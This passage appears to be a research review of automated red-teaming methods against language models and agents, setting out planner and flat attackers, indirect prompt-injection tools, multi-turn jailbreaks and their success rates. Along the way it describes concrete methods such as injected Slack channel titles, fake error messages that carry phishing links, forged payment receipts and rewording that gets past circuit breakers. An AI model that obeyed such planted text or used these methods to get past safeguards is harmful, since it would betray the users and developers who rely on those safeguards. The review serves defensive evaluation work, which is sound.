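Two attackers with the same ASR may have broken different goals, especially when the ASR is low. If they break fractions a and b of the goals, their successes must overlap on at least a + b − 1 of them. At 90% each, they overlap on at least 80% of the goals, and each can have broken at most 10% that the other did not. At 25.2% and 18.3%, the limited-budget rates on GPT-5, the overlap could be anything from no goals to all the goals Crescendo broke. Zhang and colleagues report how many goals each run added but not which ones, and their appendix compares the wording of the messages but not the goals broken.

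When two attackers break different numbers of goals, the gap is the minimum number that only the more successful one broke. In a later test with 20 messages per goal, Crescendo broke 49 of the 159 goals on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and X-Teaming broke 5, so Crescendo, the flat attacker, broke at least 44 that X-Teaming did not. On Grok 4.1 Fast, X-Teaming broke 99 and Crescendo 79, so X-Teaming broke at least 20 that Crescendo did not. On a small budget, each attacker can miss many goals that the other breaks, though more attempts might close either gap.

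Goals are also a poor substitute for failure classes, since two attackers can reach the same goal through different failures, or different goals through the same failure. The repair test gives better evidence. In a similar test, Rahman and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on SafeMTData, a set of safety conversations from the developers of ActorAttack, an earlier version of ActorBreaker.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | After training on SafeMTData |
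|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 60.0% | 12.0% |
| ActorAttack | 79.0% | 21.4% |
| X-Teaming | 85.5% | 91.8% |

The training stopped most Crescendo and ActorAttack conversations but did nothing against X-Teaming. Taken at face value, this result means that X-Teaming exploits a weakness the other two do not, which would be the best evidence so far that a planner finds a new kind of failure.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the comparison did not hold budgets equal. X-Teaming had up to 70 messages per goal and an optimiser to improve them. Without the optimiser, and with two turns for each of its ten plans, it succeeded on only 19.5% of goals against this same trained model. Second, ActorAttack also varies its strategy from goal to goal, yet the training was effective against it.

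Rahman and colleagues repeated the experiment on other models, comparing each with a copy trained only on general data. On Qwen-2.5-7B, training with SafeMTData lowered ActorAttack's success rate from 21.4% to 8.8%, but X-Teaming's only from 79.2% to 77.4%. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered X-Teaming's rate from 80.5% to 49.1%, though X-Teaming's enlarged configuration still reached 93.7%. When they trained Qwen on X-Teaming's conversations instead, X-Teaming's rate fell to 40.9% and ActorAttack's only to 18.2%. Each set of conversations thus worked best against the attack that produced it. This fits two explanations equally well: the training was too narrow, or the attacks exploit separate weaknesses. Telling these apart would require testing Crescendo on the trained models with the same restarts and optimiser as X-Teaming.

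### Removing the planner and keeping the controls

An attacker suited to that test, CrescendoX, already exists. To find out which modules matter, Zhang and colleagues started from Crescendo and replaced its modules one type at a time with those of the other attacks, using GPT-4o as the target. Replacing the prompt generator with any other reduced the success rate substantially. Changes to refinement and flow control had moderate effects, and X-Teaming's versions were worth adopting. CrescendoX therefore writes messages as Crescendo does, uses X-Teaming's optimiser and flow control, and has no planner.

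The researchers ran all three attackers on 21 targets, with five turns, 20 messages, no restarts and the five-point judge. CrescendoX scored highest on 19 of them. On GPT-5 it scored 38.7%, against 32.7% for X-Teaming and 25.2% for Crescendo. On Qwen 3.5 Flash it scored 65.4%, more than double the score of either other attacker. Crescendo scored higher than X-Teaming on 13 of the 21 targets.

Both exceptions were Claude models, on which the original Crescendo did best. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, Crescendo scored 30.8%, CrescendoX 24.5% and X-Teaming 3.1%. X-Teaming's optimiser and controls seem to have hurt its results on these targets, perhaps because retries used up a small budget.

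These results suggest that the lower level, the model that writes the messages, matters most. It must respond well to what the target has just said, and the two attackers that write each message during the conversation lead the controlled ranking. X-Teaming's most useful contribution was its procedure for repairing a weak message and deciding when to move on. This procedure decides more than wording, but it doesn't choose a strategy, and any flat attacker can use it.

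This comparison was a weak test of X-Teaming's planner, because without restarts it could use only one plan per goal. No one tested a planner that supplies varied strategies to Crescendo's message writer.

*PLAGUE* (2025) comes closer to that combination. It divides an attack among a planner, a "primer" that follows the plan to build up context, and a "finisher" that makes the final request. On Claude Opus 4.1, it did worse than existing attacks with GOAT as the finisher, but beat them with Crescendo, reaching a 67.3% success rate. Substituting ActorBreaker's planner raised the measured diversity of the attacks by 15% but barely changed their success rate.

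### A planner that chooses among existing attacks

*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) isolates a different kind of planner. The system entered Amazon's Nova AI Challenge, in which teams attacked and defended coding assistants. It has seven complete attack types, and the planner only decides which to use next. The researchers could therefore change the planner without changing the attacks.

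They treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds and must divide a fixed number of plays among them. One of their planners, upper confidence bound (UCB), picks the attack i with the highest value of

μ̂ᵢ + c√(ln n / nᵢ),

where μ̂ᵢ is the attack's success rate so far, nᵢ the number of times the planner has tried it, n the total number of attempts and c a constant, here 2. The second term rewards the planner for trying neglected attacks. After 200 attempts, it is worth 0.87 for an attack with 28 tries and 0.46 for one with 100. A second planner, Thompson sampling, draws a plausible success rate for each attack from the evidence so far and picks the highest draw. A third, epsilon-greedy, usually picks the best attack so far and sometimes a random one.

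Every test began with 200 conversations that rotated evenly through the attacks. The planner then controlled 200 more, while the baseline continued the rotation.

| Target | Fixed rotation | Epsilon-greedy | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.0% | 85.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 29.0% | 57.0% | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 80.0% | 85.0% | 87.5% | 87.0% |

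These figures measure the share of conversations in which the attack succeeded, so an attacker can raise them by repeating whatever works. The planner made a large difference on Claude, where the attacks probably varied most in effectiveness, and a small difference on models where nearly every attack worked. In a separate test, RedTreez, one of the seven attack types, succeeded on Claude 66% of the time. A planner that had learned only to use RedTreez would do about as well as the best planners in the table.

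Red-DAT, one of the system's attack types, also tests an upper level. A small network reads the conversation and steers an unchanged language model by placing learned vectors before its input. With the best mixture of training conversations, steering raised the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 37.75% to 43.0%, and on Llama-3.1-8B from 73.25% to 74.25%. These gains are far smaller than the gain from choosing well among attacks.

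The bandit planner cannot find a new technique, because it only chooses among attacks already in the system. It can also reduce the number in use. On Llama-3.1-8B, fixed rotation produced at least 16 successes with each of the seven attack types. Thompson sampling raised the overall success rate by six points, but it used one attack type in 121 of its 200 conversations and never used two of the others. One of those two, RedTreez, had succeeded in 25 of 28 conversations under fixed rotation.

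## Studies that count distinct techniques

RedTWIZ's bandit planner raised its success rate on Llama while abandoning attack types that still worked. Scoring an attacker only on successes doesn't reward it for keeping them, so a high success rate can come from very few techniques. Some recent studies therefore also count the different ways a target breaks, and attackers often rank differently by that count than by success rate.

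### Exploring and exploiting in ASPIRE

He and colleagues built ASPIRE to test agents for indirect prompt injection. It first reads the target agent's specification and lists the places where an outsider could plant text, such as a mailbox or calendar, and the tools that could do harm, such as one that sends email. It uses these lists to draw a graph of the routes by which planted text might lead to a harmful action. After each test, it updates the graph, marking steps as supported or blocked.

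Two language-model "experts" read the graph and act as the planner. Each proposes test skeletons of the form z = (C, M, E), where C is a harmful consequence, M an injection method and E the environment that holds the planted text. The Explore expert looks for consequences that no test has yet produced. The Exploit expert revises tests that nearly succeeded and checks whether confirmed attacks also work with other injection methods or in other environments. A separate executor writes the planted text and an innocent user request that will make the agent read it. A run lasts eight rounds, and each expert proposes up to eight skeletons per round.

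He and colleagues tested each expert without the other.

| Experts | ASR | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

ASR here is the share of executed tests that succeeded, whereas most other studies report the share of goals achieved. On its own, the Exploit expert had a higher success rate than the Explore expert but found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. It started from the candidate tests suggested by the initial reading of the specification and did not look beyond them, though it was not simply replaying attacks known to work.

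The instructions explain part of the gap. The Explore expert's prompt limits its search to unconfirmed consequences, and every new consequence automatically makes a new combination of C, M and E, so the count measures what the expert was instructed to produce.

It is also a weak measure of technique. The 96 vulnerabilities found by the full system combine 43 consequences and 40 environments with six injection methods. (An inventory elsewhere in the paper has only 27 environments, so the system probably gave some of them more than one name.) The vulnerabilities differ mostly in what went wrong and where the text was planted. The 24 and the 81 could both have come from the same six methods.

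When He and colleagues reran ASPIRE with defences around the target, success rate and the number of unique vulnerabilities ranked the defences differently. A detector called PI-Guard lowered the success rate most, from 52.4% to 42.0% on one benchmark, and removed 12.5% of the unique vulnerabilities. MELON, which reruns the agent with the user's task hidden to see whether it still takes the same action, removed 18.8% but left the success rate at 51.0%. All six attack methods still worked against every defence, so the defences blocked particular combinations but no entire method.

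ASPIRE's comparison with a flat attacker is uneven. The flat attacker, a general-purpose agent that probed the target freely with no graph or experts, succeeded in 0.0% of its tests, but it had to attack fixed user tasks, while ASPIRE wrote its own user requests and chose which consequences to pursue. Removing only the graph from ASPIRE also cut its success rate to zero in all seven test domains, which may mean that the remaining components could not function without it. Replacing the two experts with one generic planner that still had the graph lowered success less, from 52.4% to 34.7%.

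One technique that ASPIRE found may be a new class of failure, though it adds only one to the total. In a Slack workspace with no messages, the attacker put its text in a channel's title, and the agent acted on it by inviting outsiders to the workspace. A developer who had trained the agent to distrust messages might still have to fix this separately.

### A taxonomy in place of a planner

AutoPI's upper level is much simpler. A program goes through the 132 sub-techniques of the PIAtlas taxonomy in a fixed order and uses each as a strategy. PIAtlas treats a model's handling of planted text as a series of decisions. The model reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it as an instruction, weighs the reasons to comply, judges the situation and picks a form of reply. Each class of technique changes the part of the text that one of these decisions depends on.

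For each scenario, Damianakis and Psounis first try a ready-made injection, called the seed. If it fails, they sweep through 132 sub-techniques, with those they thought most promising near the start. For each sub-technique, a language model, Qwen3.6-35B, receives the definition, an example, the user's task and the attacker's goal, and writes a short line of text to plant. In one scenario, the seventh attempt, a line posing as an error message, got the agent to send a colleague a phishing link. If the whole sweep fails, a judge model diagnoses each failure and Qwen writes three variants of each line, keeping to the same sub-technique. The search stops at the first success, or after 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts.

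AutoPI's planner does not adapt to the target and cannot invent strategies. Whatever its upper level contributes must therefore come from forced variety rather than clever planning, which makes AutoPI useful as evidence.

Damianakis and Psounis compared it with three recent attackers on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, chat and office agents. PIMiner builds a library of strategies before the attack and draws on it during the attack, so it is also a two-level attacker. Climbing the Hill (CtH) trains a single attacker model with reinforcement learning against a series of increasingly robust targets. AutoDojo has a language model repeatedly rewrite injections using a menu of strategies. The target in the table is Qwen3.6-35B.

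| Attacker | ASR at equal cost | Classes (of 6) | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 6 | 31 | 78 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the seed only | 68.2% | 5 | 20 | 35 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 6 | 22 | 48 |
| CtH | 84.1% | 6 | 21 | 38 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2% (three of four suites) | 5 | 21 | 38 |

The comparison gives each method the same amount of computing, including any used for training. This allows AutoPI its 529 attempts per scenario, CtH 41 and PIMiner 32. AutoDojo used about three times its share and skipped the hardest suite. On the other three suites, the full sweep scored 73.6%. The coverage figures come from longer runs in which every rival used more than its equal share, so a shortage of computing does not explain their lower coverage.

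CtH broke about twice as many scenarios as the full sweep while using ten fewer techniques. More than 99% of its successes contain a claim of authority. PIMiner, which has a separate strategy library, used one more technique than CtH, which has no such library. On this evidence, a separate strategy level does little to widen the range of techniques unless something makes it switch away from those that already work.

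PIMiner and CtH also had successes in all six classes, so the sweep has no advantage in the number of classes covered. But each had only one success in scenario framing, the class that includes role-play and fiction, compared with 16 for the sweep. One example shows a developer that the weakness exists but provides very little to train on.

Six techniques, including encoding, language switching and fiction, worked only for the sweep. Fragmentation, rewording and emotional appeal worked only for its rivals. Every technique in the taxonomy therefore worked for at least one attacker. The sweep takes its techniques from a published list, so none of them was new to the field. The six that only the sweep got to work on this target are at most the middle grade of novelty. A developer who ran all three rivals would have covered 28 techniques, three fewer than the sweep did.

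### The same writer without the sweep

The version of AutoPI that only rewrites the seed is the study's closest equivalent to a flat control. It uses the same writer, judge and target as the full sweep, but only produces variants of one starting injection. With 529 attempts each, seed rewriting broke 67.0% of scenarios and the full sweep broke 42.9%.

Seed rewriting found 20 techniques in its first 100 attempts and no new ones after that. The sweep had found 24 by the same point and went on to reach 31. Seed rewriting's plateau is better evidence of a real limit than a single low count would be, because a flat attacker that only lacked time should have kept finding techniques, if slowly. But the writer's instructions partly imposed that limit by asking for variants in the same style as the seed, and 99% of the successes kept at least one of the seed's techniques. Nobody ran the same writer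 with an instruction to try something different each time.

The sweep succeeded with 12 techniques that seed rewriting never got to work, but it broke only about 23 scenarios that seed rewriting had not. The two versions together broke 670 scenarios, and seed rewriting alone broke about 647 of those. Against the current target, most of the sweep's techniques are other ways to cause failures that a developer would have seen anyway.

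They would become important after a repair. If the developer trained the model against the seed and its variants, some of those 12 techniques might still work, and those that did would deserve the highest grade. Damianakis and Psounis have not trained a defender on AutoPI's attacks, but they cite jailbreak research in which training sets of a fixed size protected better against unfamiliar attacks when they covered more skills. The sweep's output would therefore probably be more useful to a developer than an equal number of near-identical successes.

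Seed rewriting depends on having a good seed, and AgentDojo's seed was written for AgentDojo. On IPI Arena, a set of 41 scenarios for agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer, the same seed broke none of the scenarios. Rewriting it 529 times broke 12, while the sweep broke 14. That difference could easily be due to chance, but seed rewriting no longer had the large lead it had on AgentDojo.

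### How firm the coverage lead is

Damianakis and Psounis compare the methods using an equal sample of 98 successes from each. In these samples, the full sweep has 22.9 distinct techniques, PIMiner 20.4, AutoDojo 18.9, CtH 16.5 and seed rewriting 14.9. With equal samples, the sweep's lead over PIMiner falls from nine techniques to 2.5.

Two features of the data reduce that lead. AutoPI always tries the seed first, and the seed alone breaks 98 scenarios, so one template makes up a large part of AutoPI's collection. Leaving those scenarios out and drawing 132 successes from each attacker gives 26.0 techniques for the sweep and 20.8 for PIMiner. The rivals' injections also combine more techniques, with five or six sub-techniques on average against about two for a line from the sweep, which helps them most in small samples. With only eight successes each on IPI Arena, PIMiner showed 16.9 techniques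 and the sweep 8.8. Cutting the AgentDojo collections to eight successes also put PIMiner ahead, and the sweep led only from 60 successes upward.

Leaving out the scenarios that the seed breaks also changes the result of the embedding check on AutoPI's circular scoring. The sweep has no clear lead across all AgentDojo scenarios, but it leads under both encoders when the ones the seed breaks are left out, with a mean distance of 0.52 against PIMiner's 0.44 under the main encoder. The labelling may have put the rivals at a disadvantage, because the labelling model's safety filter blocked some texts. This excluded 10% of PIMiner's successes and 5% of CtH's, but hardly any of AutoPI's.

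Claude Haiku 5.5 was a far harder target. The sweep broke 6 of 97 scenarios, while PIMiner and CtH broke 5 each. AutoDojo broke 4 of the 57 scenarios it could attempt, and the sweep broke 6 of the same 57. The sweep's successes covered five classes and nine techniques, compared with four classes and seven techniques for CtH, two classes and four techniques for PIMiner, and one class and one technique for AutoDojo.

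The paper's abstract reports these results as 20% to 50% higher ASR and 25% to 400% higher class coverage, but they come from only a few successes. The seed alone broke four scenarios, and its single template accounts for three classes and five techniques. Two more successes account for the rest. The number of attempts per scenario also differed, with up to 529 for the sweep, 100 for CtH and 30 for AutoDojo. So few successes can't show that a sweep finds more kinds of failure in a robust model.

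### Holding the attacker to one technique

Damianakis and Psounis cite a result from Google's safety and security report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that bears more directly on the value of choosing a strategy separately. An adaptive attacker that could use any approach had 150 attempts at each of a set of tool-use scenarios, and Gemini 3.8 Flash survived in 60% of the scenarios. When the attacker was restricted to turn injection, where planted text imitates the formatting of a conversation, the model survived in only 36% of the same scenarios.

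Out of every 100 scenarios, the free attacker broke 40 and the restricted one broke 64, including at least 24 that the free attacker did not. The free attacker could have written everything the restricted one wrote, assuming its instructions didn't rule out turn injection. The restriction should not have helped if the free attacker was dividing its attempts well, so it must have spent some on approaches that worked less well. Whoever set the restriction in effect acted as a planner by fixing the strategy, and this exposed failures that the free search had missed.

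A simple model suggests that the free attacker might have found those failures with more time. If every attempt has the same chance of success and attempts are independent, a survival rate of 60% after 150 attempts falls to 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% after 300. Under these assumptions, fixing the technique had the same effect as doubling the number of attempts.

Real scenarios differ in difficulty, and attackers tend to succeed on the easy ones first, so the free attacker would need more than 300 attempts to catch up. If only turn injection works on some scenarios and the free attacker hardly ever tries it, the attacker might need thousands of attempts. Running it for longer would show how many it needs. If Google tried several techniques before reporting the most damaging one, the attempts spent on the others should also be counted in turn injection's total.

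This evidence favours committing to a strategy, which is almost the opposite of variety. The restricted attacker used one technique, so it would score close to zero on coverage. AutoPI's sweep makes only about 16 attempts per technique. In the simple model above, turn injection has a 0.7% chance of success per attempt, so 16 attempts would break about 10% of scenarios, whereas 150 broke 64%. A technique with a low success rate per attempt can therefore seem ineffective in a broad sweep. Giving all 34 techniques 150 attempts each would avoid this, but it would take 5,100 attempts per scenario. An adaptive planner could in principle do better by identifying early which techniques are worth more attempts.

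### EvoFlint's archive and its map

EvoFlint evolves its library of phased conversation plans to achieve both depth and variety. In each generation, a language model creates roughly 35% of the new plans by reading the transcript of an earlier attempt and revising its plan, 35% by varying a plan freely, 20% by combining phases from two plans, and 10% from scratch. After each generation, another model writes one to three lessons about the target for use in later plans.

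Qiao and colleagues give each plan s two scores,

f(s) = (share of trials that end in a violation, highest severity reached in any turn of any trial).

The second score, peak severity, helps the system keep failed plans that are still useful. A plan that draws partial compliance at the fourth turn and then meets a refusal has a success rate of zero, the same as a plan refused at every turn, but a higher peak severity. The system ranks plans by Pareto dominance, under which one plan beats another only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one.

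The archive has a cell for each of six risk categories, and each cell holds up to 15 plans. Each plan is scored against its neighbours, the plans in its cell whose descriptions are closest to its own in embedding space. Its novelty score is its average distance from those neighbours, and its performance rank is how well it does among them. A new plan enters if no plan in the cell beats it on both novelty and performance rank. A fairly successful plan that is unlike the others can therefore stay in the archive, while one of many copies of the best plan is likely to be removed.

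After five generations, EvoFlint succeeded on 98.7% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4o, 94.3% against Qwen3-32B, 59.7% against GPT-5.4 and 35.8% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its mean success rate was 72.1%, compared with 44.0% for X-Teaming with the same attacker model and judge. Qiao and colleagues describe a gap of at least 28 points on every target, but the gap is 15.6 points on Claude and 18.2 on Qwen.

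EvoFlint and X-Teaming did not have equal budgets. EvoFlint's search ran five generations of 15 candidates in six cells, with three trials each, for a total of 1,350 conversations per target. At ten turns each, that is up to 13,500 messages, or about 85 for each of the 159 goals. X-Teaming's standard settings allow at most 70 per goal, and EvoFlint then has to run its finished plans against the goals after the search. Qiao and colleagues attribute EvoFlint's lead to reuse, because a plan that works on one goal carries over to others in the category, while X-Teaming starts again for each goal. That is plausible, but they did not test a version without reuse.

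The archive for GPT-4o held 39 plans, between four and ten per category. One presents the conversation as a routine safety review of an industrial plant. Another translates the harmful request into an invented alien vocabulary, and a third has a future historian look back on a harmful policy. The last two both rely on fiction, but they would still count as separate plans under the novelty score because their descriptions have little in common. The figure of 39 therefore counts plans with different descriptions, and labelling them by technique would probably give a smaller number.

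Qiao and colleagues mainly report attack success rates by risk category. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates range from 0% on chemical and biological harms and 9% on illegal activities to 91% on cybercrime. For GPT-5.4, they are highest on cybercrime (88%) and misinformation (85%) and lowest on illegal activities (36%). A safety team can use these differences, which a single average would hide, to decide which topics need more training.

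The map's cells, however, represent harm topics, not failure classes. If Claude lets a professional pretext override its caution except where it has special safeguards, that single weakness would produce high numbers on some topics and zero on others. Two separate weaknesses that both lead to cybercrime would share a cell.

EvoFlint also has no control to show what its phased plans contribute. A suitable control would be a flat archive that stores complete conversations instead of plans, with the same cells, novelty rule, mutations and number of trials. Rainbow Teaming is the closest existing design, but its archive holds single prompts rather than conversations. Without such a control, the 28-point gain could come from the phased plans, the archive's preference for variety, the lessons carried between generations or the extra conversations.

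### The split or the demand for variety

These studies suggest that the extra techniques come mainly from requiring variety. Both single-expert versions of ASPIRE divided planning from writing in the same way, but one found more than three times as many unique vulnerabilities as the other, depending on what the planner had to look for. PIMiner and CtH have almost the same coverage, although only one of them keeps a separate store of strategies. AutoPI, whose planner only loops over a list, has the widest coverage.

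A flat attacker could also receive such a demand. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this in tests of personal assistant agents. It defines 1,080 combinations by crossing nine kinds of risk, 12 attack strategies, two stages of attack and five kinds of file that an agent rereads in later sessions, such as its long-term memory. Li, Hu and colleagues write that a generator left alone keeps returning to a few familiar pairings of risk and strategy, so they give it a running count of the cases collected for each combination and a summary of the settings and phrasings it has overused, and tell it to favour what is missing. The count is a table in a prompt, and using it does not require a second model for planning.

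Variety is harder to add when the attacker learns from reward. Wen and colleagues' flat attackers gamed their diversity rewards, and OpenAI's GPT‑Red narrowed to a small class of strategies when it trained against a single defender. Separating strategy from execution makes variety easier to enforce, because a program can mark an entry on a list as used and skip it from then on, whereas a single model under pressure to succeed can drift back to what works. This practical advantage may be the largest that two-level attackers have for coverage. But a flat attacker might do just as well if it were rewarded for techniques it had not yet used, as labelled by an independent model, and none of these studies includes such an attacker.

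Technique labels can be gamed too. An attacker that has learned to rely on claims of authority could add a sentence in French to its usual injection and be credited with language switching, even though the attack still succeeds because of the authority claim. AutoPI's writer is not trained on the labels, so it is not rewarded for doing this. With an attacker that is trained on them, researchers would have to remove the supposedly new element from each successful attack and run it again. If the attack still works, the new label should not count.

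## Failures that need several turns or steps

Labels for the text of a single attack cannot capture a failure that develops over a series of messages, such as the letter-by-letter leak of the discount code. These failures are the strongest candidates for a new failure class, because a target could learn to refuse every harmful message and still fail over a series of individually harmless ones.

A higher success rate over many turns does not prove that some failures need several turns. Each turn also gives the attacker another attempt, and the attacker learns something about the target from every reply, such as which words trigger a refusal. An attacker that gains only attempts and information could end up with a single message that works by itself in a fresh conversation. A failure needs the sequence only if the target complies at the end because of the earlier exchanges.

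### Human testers against single-turn defences

The best-known evidence is *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), in which experienced testers attacked four defended versions of Llama-3-8B through a chat window. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per goal, and up to three testers could try the same goal. An attack counted as a success only if human reviewers and GPT-4o both classified it as one. The paper compared the testers' results with those of six automated single-turn attacks, including GCG and PAIR, on the same 240 HarmBench goals.

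| Defence | Best automated attack | Any of the automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR (circuit breakers) | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT (adversarial training on internal activations) | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA (training to refuse partway through a reply) | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET (a commercial model with circuit breakers) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.4% |

The automated figures for CYGNET come from its developers' own tests. The paper's headline contrast, between success rates of over 70% for humans and single digits for automated attacks, holds for LAT and CYGNET. Humans did less well against RR, and DERTA was already weak against single prompts.

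This resembles a repair test, because three of the defences had largely stopped the single-turn attacks and conversations still got through. But the conversations were run by people and the single-turn attacks by a program, so the number of turns was not the only difference, and the researchers warn against comparing the results directly. The automated Crescendo attacks on a circuit-breaker model remove some of that doubt, since their success rate was close to the human result on RR.

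The human successes also don't all depend on a sequence of turns. About 92% of them took more than one turn, but the testers' notes suggest that some of those turns were used to learn how the defence worked. RR produces gibberish when it detects harmful content. One tester used plain questions to learn which words triggered this, then started over with invented words in their place. The final attack might have fitted into one message. The study's taxonomy includes a tactic, "Hidden Intention Streamline", for turns that look harmless separately but add up to a harmful request. It worked on all four defences, but so did obfuscation and direct requests.

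### The same goals with and without turns

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu et al., 2026) compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks on the same goals. Its benchmark contains 10,389 scripted conversations for 2,665 harmful goals. Three fine-tuned language models wrote the scripts, each with two to six user messages, without seeing any replies. Four open models then answered them. A script entered the benchmark if it succeeded in at least 75% of model-judge pairs and stayed close in meaning to its goal. A rewriting model revised scripts with mixed results, and the script-writing models were trained on the successful ones for the next round.

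For scripts of each length, the researchers had another model, ADV-LLM, write single-turn jailbreaks with the same goals. The multi-turn scripts succeeded more often, and the gap widened as the scripts got longer. In the five harm categories where single-turn prompts did worst, six-turn scripts raised the success rate by up to 44.8%.

That figure probably overstates how much the extra turns contribute. The scripts had already passed a test of effectiveness, while ADV-LLM wrote its prompts afresh. Choosing the categories with the lowest single-turn scores also favours large gains, because some of those scores will be low by chance. The judges add uncertainty too. On DeepSeek-R1-7B, Llama Guard scored the benchmark at 83.3% and GPT-4o-mini at 26.6%. Song and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that Llama Guard had flagged 60% of that model's harmless replies.

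A smaller test avoids the selection. Without further training, the script-writers extended 50 unfamiliar harmful requests from another dataset.

| Target | Original request | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The gains are much smaller, at 3 to 13 points for the shorter scripts, and they include any benefit from rewording the request. Going beyond six turns made little difference on two targets and lowered the success rate on Llama.

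Extra attempts can account for much larger gaps between multi-turn and single-turn success rates. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that one automated attacker succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% with one, and credits the attacker's use of feedback from the target's replies. But five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time (1 − 0.65⁵). Five fresh single-turn attempts would probably do somewhat worse, because some goals are harder than others. Without running them, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the conversation.

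*SEMA-Auto* (2026) argues that if a success at any of N turns counts, a multi-turn attacker should be compared with a single-turn attacker's ASR@N, and that a multi-turn attacker that scores lower is weaker than plain retrying. The paper therefore scores only the final turn, which requires the attacker to detect when its attack is complete. The drawback is that this rule excludes harmful replies that the attacker obtained earlier but did not detect.

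### Rewriting conversations as single prompts

A more direct test puts the tester's messages from a multi-turn attack into a single prompt. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *One-Shot is Enough* with the 537 successful conversations from the human study. Their method, M2S (multi-turn to single-turn), deletes the target's replies and formats the tester's messages as a bulleted list, a numbered list or a piece of code. They sent the original conversations and the single-prompt versions to four models. GPT-4o scored the replies for harm from 0 to 1, and they counted a score of at least 0.25 as a success.

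| Target | Original conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Code | Best of three formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 81.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 83.2% | 87.3% | 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 88.8% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 70.6% |

In the last column, the rewrites get three chances and the original conversation gets only one, so the paper's headline gain of 17.5 points on GPT-4o is not a fair comparison. Individually, the formats mostly raised the success rate on GPT-4o and Mistral, changed it by at most about five points on GPT-4o-mini, and lowered it by 4 to 8 points on Llama. Ha and colleagues repeated the test on two other sets of conversations, and the code format beat the original on all four models both times.

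Two features of the test favour the rewrites. The testers had shaped their messages in response to a different target, so the replayed messages could not react to the new target's replies, which is what makes conversation useful. The judge also read only the last reply of each conversation, whereas the reply to a rewrite could also answer the earlier questions. However, the low threshold hides some loss of quality. On GPT-4o-mini, the share of replies with the maximum harm score fell from 31.7% to between 15.6% and 22.9%, depending on the format.

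Even so, most of these attacks ultimately did not need several turns. A target that complies with the single-prompt rewrite can't be relying on its own earlier replies, because the prompt doesn't contain them. In those cases, the weakness is better described as a failure to recognize what the parts of a request add up to, whether they arrive together or separately. Spreading the parts over several turns is then one way to exploit that weakness, not a separate failure class. The same would be true of the letter-by-letter leak if its ten questions worked in one prompt.

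The rewrites do not show that a single-turn search would have found these prompts. People developed the original attacks over many exchanges, using what each reply revealed, and M2S started from the finished conversations. An attacker restricted to single messages might write an equivalent prompt too rarely to find one within any realistic budget. To find out, researchers would have to give such an attacker the same goals and many attempts, without showing it the conversations.

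Ha and colleagues also did not send the rewrites to the four defended models that the testers had originally broken. This matters because the defences made the human result look like a new class of failure. If RR and LAT stopped the rewrites but not the conversations, the use of several turns would be part of the failure after all. Some defences may stop rewrites more often than conversations. Llama Guard, used as a filter on the prompts, passed 66.1% of the original conversations but only 57% to 59% of the rewrites in any one format, perhaps because the harmful purpose is easier to detect when all the messages are in one place.

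The researchers also looked for tactics that depend on conversation, and name two that work less well in a single prompt: telling the model to continue after a refusal, and inventing a moral dilemma. Their counts give little support to this. Of the 18 conversations that used the first tactic, one fell from a high harm score to zero when rewritten as a single prompt, and two rose from near zero to a high score. For the moral dilemma, four of 77 fell and 13 rose.

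A less drastic edit would help separate these cases. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) leaves the attacker's messages as they are and measures how much of the earlier history can be removed before the attack stops working. If the last message succeeds without any history, the earlier turns were attempts or reconnaissance. If it needs a particular exchange from six turns earlier, that exchange is part of the failure, and a developer knows where to look for the cause.

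### Agents that act in many steps

An agent with tools can do harm by sending a payment or an email, and a conversation gives an attacker more ways to make it do so. *APort Vault* (2026) compares single-turn and multi-turn attempts to make a payment agent send money when nothing but the model's own refusal could stop the payment. Across seven categories of attack, 10 of about 38,000 single-turn attempts succeeded, compared with 130 of about 36,000 multi-turn attempts. Nearly all of the difference came from forged receipts, which worked once in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. In the other six categories combined, single-turn attempts succeeded 9 times and multi-turn attempts 18 times.

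A forged receipt may be more believable when it can refer to earlier turns in the conversation. If so, the sequence would be part of the failure. But the successes came from one cluster of sessions, so they may reflect a single idea that someone repeated. Either way, the average advantage of 13 to 1 would mislead a developer, because using several turns made little difference for most techniques.

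Extra turns made little difference in another agent test. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) describes an attacker trained to make a tool-using agent misuse its tools. On the hardest tasks, its success rate peaked at 77.4% when it had up to three turns and 73.1% when it could send one longer message. Even with room for a longer message, the single-turn attacker settled on prompts of about 70 tokens. The attack worked by finding one instruction that got past the agent's guardrails, and planning over several turns added little.

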